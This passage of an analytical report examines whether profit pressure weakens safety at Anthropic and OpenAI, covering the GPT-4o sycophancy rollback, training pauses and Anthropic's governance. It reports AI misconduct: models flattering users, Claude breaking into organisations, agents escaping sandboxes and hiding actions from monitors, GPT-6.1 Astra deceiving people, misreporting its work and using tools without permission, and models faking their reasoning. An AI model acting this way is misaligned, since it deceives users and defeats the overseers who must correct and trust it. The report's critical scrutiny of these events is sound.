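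- During the 2000s large movements in the oil price changed how much cash oil companies had to spend on their other businesses.

The three tests compared affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones. Together, the results imply that a one-standard-deviation rise in cash flow reduces injuries by 8.4% to 11.9%. The oil test is the weakest because it covered only 150 affected workplaces at 19 companies. Some hidden factor could explain any one of the three results, but to explain all of them, hidden factors would have to work in the same direction each time.

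*Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that workplaces became less safe after a company broke the terms of its loans and its lenders gained more control. But *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found that companies followed by more analysts have fewer injuries, and that their managers are more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors. Scrutiny from analysts may therefore make a company safer, although the targets they set may make it more dangerous.

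The comparison with AI companies is loose, because a frontier developer that can raise tens of billions of dollars is hardly short of money in the usual sense. However, Anthropic's fixed contracts for computing power are a little like debt. The 5% to 15% increase in injuries is also moderate. It suggests that financial pressure makes an existing risk somewhat worse, but doesn't show that a listed company must be reckless. As with the safety climate studies, results about common injuries may not apply to disasters.

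### The argument that safety pays

Many people in business would say that this picture is too gloomy, because customers don't want a product that fails, so safety often helps profit. A company that lets an AI agent work on its files will pay more for one that doesn't delete them, and a bank is unlikely to buy a chatbot that reveals its clients' balances. In the multitask formula, this is the case where C12 is negative or sales already measure a good part of safety.

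Accidents are also expensive because they stop production, lead injured workers to sue and make recruitment harder. Cohn and Wardlaw found that a company's value was 6.1% lower for each one-standard-deviation rise in its injury rate, though they couldn't rule out other explanations. OHS Insider reported on another study, which found that organisations that managed safety and operations together did well at both. Tompa, one of the researchers, took this to mean that there is no trade-off between the two, but it could also mean that good managers tend to be good at several things.

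The largest direct test, however, found that organisations that provided safe workplaces were less likely to survive. *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival* (Pagell, Parkinson and colleagues, 2020) followed more than 100,000 organisations in Oregon over 25 years. Those with claims for disabling injuries lasted up to 56% longer than those without, according to Fisher College of Business' *Worker safety negatively relates to organizational survival, study finds*. Most of the research team had expected the opposite. The survival advantage for organisations with claims was greatest among large, old ones and slight or absent among those with fewer than 30 employees. High injury costs were more likely to threaten the survival of young or fast-growing organisations.

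The data couldn't explain why injuries were associated with survival, and the researchers acknowledged that some companies are both safe and competitive. The study still refutes the claim that safety generally pays. It is weaker evidence about frontier developers, which are young and growing quickly but also very large.

Companies may underinvest in safety even when it is profitable. They spend the money now, but the savings come slowly and are hard to prove because they come from accidents that didn't happen. Cohn and Wardlaw argued that a company short of cash may therefore turn down profitable safety spending. This would reconcile their two main findings, that injuries reduce a company's value and that financial pressure increases injuries.

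A more ambitious version of the argument is that one safe company can improve a whole industry. If it wins customers and good staff because people trust it, its rivals have to match it. Customers can also encourage this deliberately. American government agencies often restrict bids from companies with poor safety records, and Caskey and Ozel found that the link between profit forecasts and injuries was weaker among companies that relied on government contracts. Some AI companies have imitated each other's safety frameworks, although the Seoul summit also did much to spread them.

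However, rivals will copy only the safety practices that customers can see. They can publish a framework in a few weeks, whereas a well-staffed monitoring team costs money every month and few buyers will ever ask about it. The safe company also has to stay near the front, because if its precautions make it fall behind and lose most of its customers, rivals will conclude that safety is bad for business.

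### Who bears the cost

Safety and profit conflict least when the people harmed by a failure can quickly make the company lose money. A customer whose files an agent deletes can cancel the contract that day. Consistent with this, Caskey and Ozel found that the effect of earnings pressure was weaker in highly unionised industries and in states where injuries raised an employer's insurance costs more. Managers there faced similar forecasts but had a stronger financial reason to keep people safe.

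The agreement is weaker when the harm falls on outsiders. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2022 study by Thomas and colleagues, who found that companies trying to meet profit forecasts released 15% more toxic substances into the environment. The neighbours who breathe these substances have no contract with the company that they could cancel. If a criminal uses an AI model to empty someone's bank account, the victim also has no contract to cancel, and would struggle to show which company's model the criminal used.

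A law that made AI companies pay for all such harm would help, but it couldn't fully solve the problem for the largest disasters, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a two-month delay would cost a developer $3 billion and reduce the chance of a $5 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The delay would save society $5 billion on average, so it would be worth the cost. But if the developer is worth $1.3 trillion, roughly the value of Anthropic's outstanding shares on their first day of trading, its shareholders could lose at most that much. The delay would save them $1.3 billion on average, less than half of what it would cost them. If the delay reduced the chance of disaster by a full percentage point, it would save them $13 billion on average, and they should want to wait.

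Competition can weaken safety even at a company that would suffer as much as everyone else from a disaster it caused. In the race model, teams in this position still cut their precautions because each fears that another will win. Such a developer could accept every argument for safety and still launch early if it believed that its rival would launch anyway.

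## Safety decisions made under pressure from usage, revenue and rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI had conflicting evidence about an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users who tried the update liked it, but some of OpenAI's own testers felt that something was slightly off. The company gave more weight to the users' response and began releasing the update, then started withdrawing it four days later.

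### The GPT-4o update

The updated GPT‑4o flattered users. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* describes the model endorsing harmful ideas. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

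OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the higher-rated kinds more likely. The rating combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually indicates a real fault, but people also like to be told they are right, so the new signal can reward flattery. OpenAI believes that this signal, together with other changes that had each looked good alone, weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

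OpenAI didn't catch the update's sycophancy in its review before launch. Automated test results were generally good, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. A later A/B test, which tracked the ratings and habits of a small group of users trying the new version, also gave positive results. Some of the experts who talk to each new model before launch were uneasy, mainly about its tone and style, but none of them named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of their doubts alone, but decided to launch it, which it later admitted was "the wrong call".

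The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked, because it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and OpenAI had just used such ratings to train the model. A model trained to earn good ratings will naturally do well on a test that counts them. The testers' unease came from a different source, so it deserved more weight than its vagueness suggested.

Still, the decision to launch is easier to criticise in hindsight. Testers of any product have vague misgivings, and OpenAI hasn't said how many earlier updates felt odd to somebody and then caused no trouble. Its account also doesn't mention revenue or a deadline, so the case shows OpenAI giving user ratings more weight than expert judgement, which is only indirect evidence of commercial pressure. The account is better evidence than most because OpenAI published it about a week after the launch and volunteered the testers'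 doubts, which outsiders might never have learned about. But it didn't say who made the decision or how many people the model harmed. The mistake did OpenAI little harm, since reversing the update took about a day and returned users to the previous version.

OpenAI then changed its launch rules. It promised to treat behavioural problems, including deception, hallucination and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In principle, testers' concerns can now block a launch despite good metrics, which is hard to arrange in a company that rewards measurable results. Someone must still decide how serious those concerns have to be to justify blocking a launch.

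### Zoë Hitzig and advertising in ChatGPT

User approval is worth more to a company that sells advertising, because people who keep talking to its chatbot see more ads. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, for American users on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had been a researcher there for two years, resigned the week the tests began and explained why in a New York Times essay.

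Hitzig worried that advertisements based on people's ChatGPT conversations could manipulate them in ways nobody yet understands, though she didn't object to all advertising. She said people had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and beliefs, partly because they thought it had no motive of its own. She expected OpenAI's first advertisements to follow its published rules but was less confident about later ones, because the company would by then depend on the income and have strong reasons to relax the rules. She compared OpenAI to Facebook, which promised users control over their data in its early years and later went back on it. She suggested alternatives, such as charging businesses more to pay for free access, or giving an independent body real control over how the company uses conversations.

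OpenAI says advertising lets it offer ChatGPT to people who can't pay. It has promised to label advertisements, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence what the model writes. It has also promised not to give advertisers people's conversations or place advertisements beside sensitive subjects such as health and politics.

Hitzig predicted what incentives would do, without accusing OpenAI of having broken a rule. The GPT-4o update gives her prediction some support, because a signal that favoured short-term approval made the model more flattering, though nobody intended that. OpenAI's promise to keep advertisements out of answers doesn't fully address this problem, since a model could still become more flattering to keep people talking. Outsiders could check her prediction over time by recording each change to the advertising rules and testing whether people who see advertisements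 get more agreeable answers than those who don't.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause building more powerful models whenever "our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". It withdrew that commitment in February 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

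Under version 3.0, Anthropic no longer has to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported. The requirement to pause used to depend on whether Anthropic's safeguards were good enough for its models, and now also depends on how close its rivals are, as precautions do in the race model. Anthropic judges both itself. Several developers now release comparable models every few months, so it could conclude in good faith that it never has a significant lead.

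The change had a precedent in a version from 2024, which said that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a rival had crossed a capability threshold without taking equivalent measures. Under duties added in version 3.0, Anthropic now publishes regular reports on the risks of its models and a plan of its intended safety work. It also separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

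Anthropic's main reason was that "if one AI developer paused development to implement safety measures" while others carried on without them, the world could become less safe. The least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Co-founder Jared Kaplan made a similar argument to Time magazine. The company also said that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could meet some of the strictest security requirements alone.

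Chris Painter of METR welcomed the new reports but worried about losing the thresholds. He told Time that a fixed threshold makes a company stop and think at a set point, and that without one the danger may rise so gradually that nobody raises a warning. This is close to what happened with the shuttle's O-rings.

Kaplan's argument works only if rivals would carry on if Anthropic stopped, and if having Anthropic in the lead makes them more careful. Both are plausible, but any developer can make the same argument about itself. If they all do, none will stop, even those that would have agreed to stop together. But the old pledge may have been less valuable than it looked. If admitting that a model has crossed a threshold means halting the business, the people who interpret the tests have a strong reason to find that it hasn't.

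This is one of the better-documented cases because both versions of the policy are public, but the motive is harder to establish. Dropping the pledge cost Anthropic no money and removed the risk of a very expensive pause, so it was in the company's commercial interest, whether or not that was the reason. Outsiders lost a promise they could have held Anthropic to.

### Models held back and training paused

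Both companies have also given things up for safety, or said that they did:

| Decision | What prompted it | Whether it has ended |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic keeps the first Claude back, 2022 | Fear of speeding up a race; no public harm | Yes, with Claude's release in March 2023 |
| Anthropic withholds Mythos from the public, April 2026 | Its hacking ability; no public harm known at the time | No, only selected users have the original version |
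| OpenAI stops staff using a long-running model, by July 2026 | New kinds of failure during internal use | Partly, with limited access restored |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks, summer 2026 | The Hugging Face attack | Yes, and its largest run restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic pauses hacking tests and riskier training environments, summer 2026 | Claude's break-ins at real organisations | Mostly, though some environments were still paused on 31 August |
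| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models, September 2026 | A model's limited escape to the internet | Yes, on 1 October |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Poor results in internal tests before release | No, but OpenAI is reusing the underlying model |

Delaying the release of the first Claude may have been the most expensive of these decisions. *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) explains that Anthropic trained the model in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and became the best-known AI company in the world. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, saying it was no longer as far ahead of what the public could already use. Nobody can say whether a chatbot from a small, unknown company would have matched ChatGPT's success. Anthropic also published its account after ChatGPT had made its restraint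 look generous. Even so, the company had a working model and didn't sell it, although nobody had yet been hurt.

Withholding Mythos probably cost less, because Anthropic could still supply it to selected organisations. Around the time of that decision, in early April, the company began moving about 150 product engineers and other staff to security, reliability and privacy, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks*. Those engineers would otherwise have been improving products that customers pay for. Claude had broken into a real organisation in January, but nobody at Anthropic knew about it yet.

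OpenAI's long-running model is a smaller case. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff using the model ran into failures that OpenAI's usual pre-release tests hadn't covered. OpenAI stopped access, built new tests and monitoring based on them, and then restored access for some people. It considers this a success for iterative deployment, which is fair as long as the failures stay inside the company.

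### OpenAI's two training pauses

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI at first stopped its most capable models from running any research task that could execute code or reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release. During this response, on 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached "Critical", its safety framework's highest level of hacking ability. Axios thought this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking risks.

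OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the work came with "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company gave no dollar figure, but estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. It will keep paying for that monitoring long after the pause.

A company seeking to raise up to $20 billion can afford to release a new model two weeks late. If the company earns $50 billion a year, the annualised figure that OpenAI was reportedly quoting to investors in October, and the model would raise its revenue by 10%, the delay would cost about $190 million in sales. The 10% is invented, and the delay could cost far more if customers moved to a rival and stayed there.

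The pause was also only partial. OpenAI acknowledges that it didn't halt all research, and existing products stayed on sale. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, some large training runs for later versions of Astra waited longer than two weeks, and the company was still holding back some smaller experiments after the largest run restarted. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after its warning. By then it had concluded that the model did reach the Critical level, and it limited what the public version would do for hackers. Critics can reasonably ask whether four weeks was long enough, though OpenAI can answer that it used the time to build protections it had previously lacked.

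The September pause followed a smaller incident, in which a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access and OpenAI contained it. This time the company stopped most work with its most capable models for 11 days. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the holes they had found and resumed training on 1 October. It added that agents could not trivially use any of the routes to the internet while hiding from its monitors.

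It was better for OpenAI to stop training after a near miss than after an attack, and a company that only wanted good publicity would have had little reason to look so hard for its own weaknesses. But OpenAI decided alone when it was safe to restart. It announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). The day before, METR and Redwood Research had published a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

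### Anthropic's pauses

In summer 2026, Anthropic paused outside contractors' hacking tests of unreleased models and, for a short time, its own. It also paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, for several weeks according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). When Anthropic described the pauses on 31 August, most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments were waiting for human review and others for an improved classifier.

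The end date of Anthropic's pause on contractors' tests is unclear. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that the company was lifting the pause, but Gizmodo found no date in the same announcement and got no immediate answer when it asked. Anthropic published no estimate of the cost. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the announcement, judged Anthropic's training pause to be smaller than OpenAI's.

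In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but it paused some training that summer anyway, so a company can still pause without a pledge. However, OpenAI was pausing during much the same period, so neither company fell far behind the other. That made the decision easier than the one version 3.0 was written for, in which Anthropic would have to pause while its rivals continued.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

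On 28 September OpenAI announced that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. In internal tests the model deceived people more often than its predecessor did. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it used outside tools and services without asking for permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and reporting its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

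OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra at an awkward time. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* noted that Anthropic launched a new model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on the same day, and that OpenAI's annual developer conference was about to begin. The shelved model had also fixed an earlier fault that users disliked, a tendency to be lazy, so OpenAI gave up at least one improvement that customers would have noticed.

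Several things make the sacrifice look smaller. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so OpenAI still had a strong model on sale. The company is keeping the underlying model and plans to find the cause of the problem and train the behaviour out, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. A model that misreports its work is also a bad product, and businesses that lost data to it would have complained. OpenAI was also under legal pressure from Florida's attorney general, who had asked a court to stop it from training or releasing new models without outside checks, and had invited Sam Altman to join the request if he meant what he had said about slowing down. An OpenAI spokesperson replied in general terms that governments have a necessary role in setting standards.

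The evidence is fairly good, because a named official gave specific reasons and OpenAI is unlikely to have invented faults in its own model. OpenAI hasn't published the model's scores or the level it had to reach, so outsiders can't tell how badly the model failed. After the GPT-4o update, the company promised to treat certain behaviours, including deception, as grounds for blocking a launch. It hasn't said that this rule was the reason for its decision, but the decision is what one would expect if staff were following the rule.

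### What employees told reporters

In November 2026, the news site Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The report drew on accounts from more than two dozen unnamed people. Some employees thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether. Employees and researchers told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

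In the most specific claims, sources told Mills that some models had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it to satisfy the people watching. If true, this would weaken the monitoring that OpenAI partly relied on when it restarted training. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) had raised a similar doubt in August, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company designs its training to make such concealment less likely. OpenAI's monitors also inspect a model's internal activity, so they don't depend entirely on what it writes.

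An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us". The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed a recent model's pre-training (the first and longest stage of training) to improve security. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* noted that neither company's executives had directly answered the charge about profits.

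That charge is hard to answer because it is about what executives might do. Mills reported no case of executives overruling safety staff and releasing a model. The models that worried her sources were still unreleased, as they should be if the staff were right about them. Her report is therefore better evidence that employees distrust their leaders than that the leaders have done what employees fear.

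Jacob Coxon, who resigned as a researcher at Anthropic in September, gave a similar warning. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were both "gambling with our lives", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). He added that some people working on AI believed it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. On the day of Anthropic's stock-market listing, he spoke outside its headquarters to more than 100 protesters, who wanted a ban on AI systems that build more powerful AI by themselves.

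Dario Amodei responded to Coxon with an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down and for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies. He later compared recent progress to a car that used to do 60 miles an hour and could now do 200, and said that Anthropic had chosen to drive at 90. By his own figures, the company is still moving 50% faster than before, so "slowing down" here means speeding up by less than it could. METR put the increase higher, estimating that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. Neither figure shows that Anthropic is reckless, because it may have become more careful as it sped up.

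### Growth and culture at Anthropic

While Coxon criticized the direction of the whole industry, Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, examined how growth had affected one company. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from AI safety research, and many belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. By November 2026, the company had more than 5,000 staff. Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

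This is believable, since a company that hires thousands of people quickly can't choose them all for their interest in safety. But five sources can't show how the typical employee now thinks. Nolan also quotes Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, who said many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company "most likely" to get everyone killed. Adler was reporting other people's opinions, and he never worked at Anthropic.

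Anthropic's spokesperson answered that the company wants to start a "race to the top" by showing that a careful developer can also succeed commercially. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO* that Amodei has said he spends up to 40% of his time on the company's culture. If accurate, that is a large share of a chief executive's time, though it doesn't show whether the effort works.

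### How far to trust the testimony

Reporters hear disproportionately from worried people, because employees who think everything is going well have little reason to call. Mills's two dozen sources are also a small fraction of the staff at the two companies, one of which employs about 5,300 people, and some of the sources worked elsewhere. Her word "many" could mean a tenth of the safety researchers or most of them.

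Selection also happens earlier, when a company hires. Anthropic attracted people who already thought AI might be catastrophic, so alarm among them is less surprising than it would be at a bank. *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard*, an opinion column published by NDTV, cites former employees who said colleagues found it difficult to contradict the company's view on existential risk. If that is right, some staff may sound more frightened than they are. The same pressure to agree could also stop people from questioning Anthropic's belief that it must stay ahead of less careful rivals.

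Anonymity lets people speak without losing their jobs. Mills presumably knows who her sources are, but her readers can't tell whether a source tests models for dangerous abilities or only heard about the tests from someone else. They also can't tell whether several sources were repeating one colleague's account.

Employees' shareholdings mostly make their public warnings more credible, because those who speak out risk their own money. NPR estimated Anthropic employees' holdings at $232 billion, or about $44 million each. If that includes the seven founders' stakes of more than $20 billion each, the average for everyone else is nearer $17 million. Non-founders could sell at most 10% of their holdings on the first day, so most of their wealth still depended on the share price. Coxon reportedly left before his shares had vested, which suggests that he meant what he wrote, though he could still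 be wrong.

For the same reason, outsiders can't take much comfort from the thousands who said nothing. Amodei has worried about how large sums of money affect people's commitment. Anthropic asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety and its shares fell to zero, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*, which repeated other outlets' reports. Their answers may not show how committed they are, because most can guess what the company wants to hear.

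A warning about frighteningly powerful models can also work as an advertisement for them. Investors don't seem to have taken the Axios report that way. In early trading on the day it appeared, Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price for the first time, according to IBTimes UK. But technology shares had already been falling for other reasons, so the drop may have been unrelated to the report.

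### What the decisions have in common

Developers withheld models from the public before anyone was hurt, but they mostly paused training and testing only after an escape. Anthropic held back the first Claude and Mythos, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, because of what the models might do. Both companies' summer pauses followed break-ins at real organisations, and OpenAI's September pause followed an escape it had contained.

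A likely reason is that both companies already had release gates, but until summer 2026 they had much weaker checks on training runs and tests, which many people assumed couldn't hurt outsiders. In two partial exceptions, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments in April, before it knew of any break-in, and delayed pre-training for security, though it hasn't said when or for how long.

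The training pauses were also short, and neither company stopped selling its main products. OpenAI did withdraw a version of GPT-4o from customers, but it had an earlier version ready to replace it. A company could make these decisions without giving up much revenue.

The cases can't show how often companies put safety first. A bad decision to launch becomes public when something goes wrong, but outsiders learn of a good decision to wait only if the company announces it. Nobody outside the companies knows how many other launches went ahead despite a tester's doubts. It is also unclear how much any pause reduced the danger, because the developers themselves judged whether their fixes were good enough.

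A harder test would be for a company to hold back a finished model that customers want, for many months, while a rival sells one just as good. The closest case so far is Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude, which it made when it had no public shareholders and almost no revenue to lose.

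## Ownership and boards designed to limit profit pressure

Anthropic had no public shareholders who could object when it decided not to release its first chatbot in 2022. It has them now, and OpenAI hopes to have them soon. Both companies have arranged their ownership, in quite different ways, so that directors can give up profit for safety even if investors object.

### What a public benefit corporation may and must do

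Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Such a company names a public purpose in its charter. Anthropic's prospectus, quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, lists what the directors must balance: shareholders' financial interests, "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct" and the stated purpose. Delaware law doesn't specify how much weight each should get, but it requires the company to report to shareholders at least every two years on how it has pursued its purpose.

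The extra freedom is clearest when somebody wants to buy the company. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Twitter. Elon Musk offered far more than the directors' advisers thought Twitter was worth, so in Gadinis's view the directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered whether he was the right one.

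Public benefit status makes less difference when a board delays a model. Courts give the directors of ordinary companies a lot of discretion, and a board that held a model back could usually argue that an accident would cost shareholders more in the end. The status matters most when that argument fails because the delay protects outsiders and will never pay for itself.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. In a listed company they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's closing price on its first day, $2 million would buy about 20,600 shares, so many investment funds qualify, and a charity worried about AI could buy enough shares to sue. Either would probably lose, because directors have done their duty if their decision was informed, free of conflicts of interest and one that a sensible person could approve. People harmed by a model might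 sue over the harm, but they can't sue the directors for neglecting the public. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel at the time, told TIME in May 2024 that the status gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate".

Listed public benefit corporations offer little precedent for Anthropic. They include the glasses retailer Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade. All are much smaller than Anthropic, and none has had to decide whether its next product might cause a catastrophe.

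### Who controls Anthropic

A permissive law does little if directors care mainly about profit, so Anthropic's founders also wanted a say over who the directors would be. In 2023 they set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as five people who have no financial interest in the company and can choose some of its directors. Executives picked the first five trustees. Current trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the American central bank, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert.

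The prospectus Anthropic published in October 2026 divides its shares into five classes:

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | Ordinary matters, with 49.9% of the votes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company run by the seven co-founders | Ordinary matters, with 50.1% of the votes from a single share |
| T | The trust | Electing and removing a majority of directors |
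| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | Almost nothing |

Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share. Anthropic can issue any number of new shares without reducing the founders' 50.1% of the vote, and it told investors that the arrangement has no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

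As Boston 25 News explains, the trust elects three of Anthropic's seven directors outright. It also nominates a fourth, but it can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. Most reports therefore slightly overstate the trust's power when they say it chooses four directors. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors on the nominating committee, but it exempts Anthropic because the trust controls a majority of the board. Anthropic is using the exemption to give a seat to Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario Amodei's sister, according to a report carried by KSL. The exemption has therefore helped the founders limit the trust's power over the fourth board seat.

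The board also has a safety and risk committee with two members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. Narasimhan has useful experience because he runs the drug company Novartis, which can't sell a medicine until regulators have accepted evidence that it is safe. Liddell is a former White House official. Neither is an AI safety researcher. Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely for his newsletter, thezvi, makes a similar criticism of the trust, which he considers good at corporate governance but not really an AI safety body.

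### If shareholders object to a delay

Suppose Anthropic finishes a model that customers want, and its testers find that the model sometimes hides what it is doing. The board votes to hold it back for six months. A rival launches something just as good, and Anthropic's share price falls by a fifth.

Angry shareholders could try to vote out the three directors they help to elect. But if four of the seven founders support the delay, they can use the Class F share to outvote all other shareholders. Outsiders hold less than the remaining 49.9% of votes, because that figure includes the founders' ordinary shares. Shareholders could also sue, but a board that had read the test results and had no conflict of interest would have a good defence. If shareholders sold their shares instead, it would be more expensive for Anthropic to raise money, although by Mowshowitz's account the company had about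 $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before it went public.

Investors therefore can't force a release that the founders oppose. The case is harder when the founders want to release the model and the trust's directors don't. The founders can fill three seats and the trust can fill three, which leaves the decision to the seventh director. If that director sides with the founders, the trust can't remove him unless the nominating committee agrees. If the seat is empty and the board splits three to three, the motion fails. A tie would therefore delay the launch if every model needs the board's approval, but would allow it if executives may launch unless the board stops them.

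The question may never reach the board, because executives make most decisions about models. The trust can't give them orders, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that it can't dismiss the chief executive either. It can only replace directors and hope the new ones act differently, which may take too long when a launch is a week away.

The trust should gain power as the founders leave. Their Class F share begins to lapse once no more than two of them or their successors remain. After that, the other directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder. Mowshowitz thinks the trust will then run the company, but he expects this to happen only after AI has changed the world as Anthropic predicts.

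### Whether the founders could dissolve the trust

Shareholders used to have more power over Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. A May 2024 online post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and criticized Anthropic for not publishing the details. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) still described a "kill switch" that would let a large enough majority of shareholders end the trust.

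The rule had changed by the time of the listing. Dissolving the trust now requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority of the shareholders with voting rights, according to NPR, so outside investors can no longer do it by themselves.

Roberto Tallarita argues that insiders can still cancel the trust's control. If the trust wanted to hold back an advanced model for extra tests, he told NPR, the founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee" and do so. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus the same way. The founders have the strongest reason to do this when the trust does its job by refusing something they want.

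Tallarita had already drawn a general lesson from events at OpenAI. In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), quoted in Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023), he wrote that a company serious about a social purpose "must constrain the power of both investors and executives". He expected even inventive structures to struggle against the profit motive, a tendency that the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call "amoral drift". Anthropic meets only half of Tallarita's standard, because it tightly constrains outside investors but its executives are the people best placed to overrule the trust that is supposed to check their decisions.

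Two details make the danger smaller than it sounds. The founders must be unanimous, so any one of them could save the trust. Employees' Class E votes, according to Mowshowitz, depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. The staff with the most say over the trust would therefore be those who had pledged the most, and a fall in the price of those shares wouldn't make them poorer, though it would leave less for causes they care about. But a founder who quits can lose their place in Founder LLC, so one who resigned in protest at a launch might give up their influence just when it was needed to protect the trust.

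### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic warns investors that its directors may make choices that harm the business, even in the long run, and that these could lower the value of its shares, according to an early copy of the filing seen by Reuters (*Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*). It also warns that it may delay or abandon opportunities, and that the trust and the founders may want different things from other shareholders. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that some investors might pay less for the shares because of the company's legal status.

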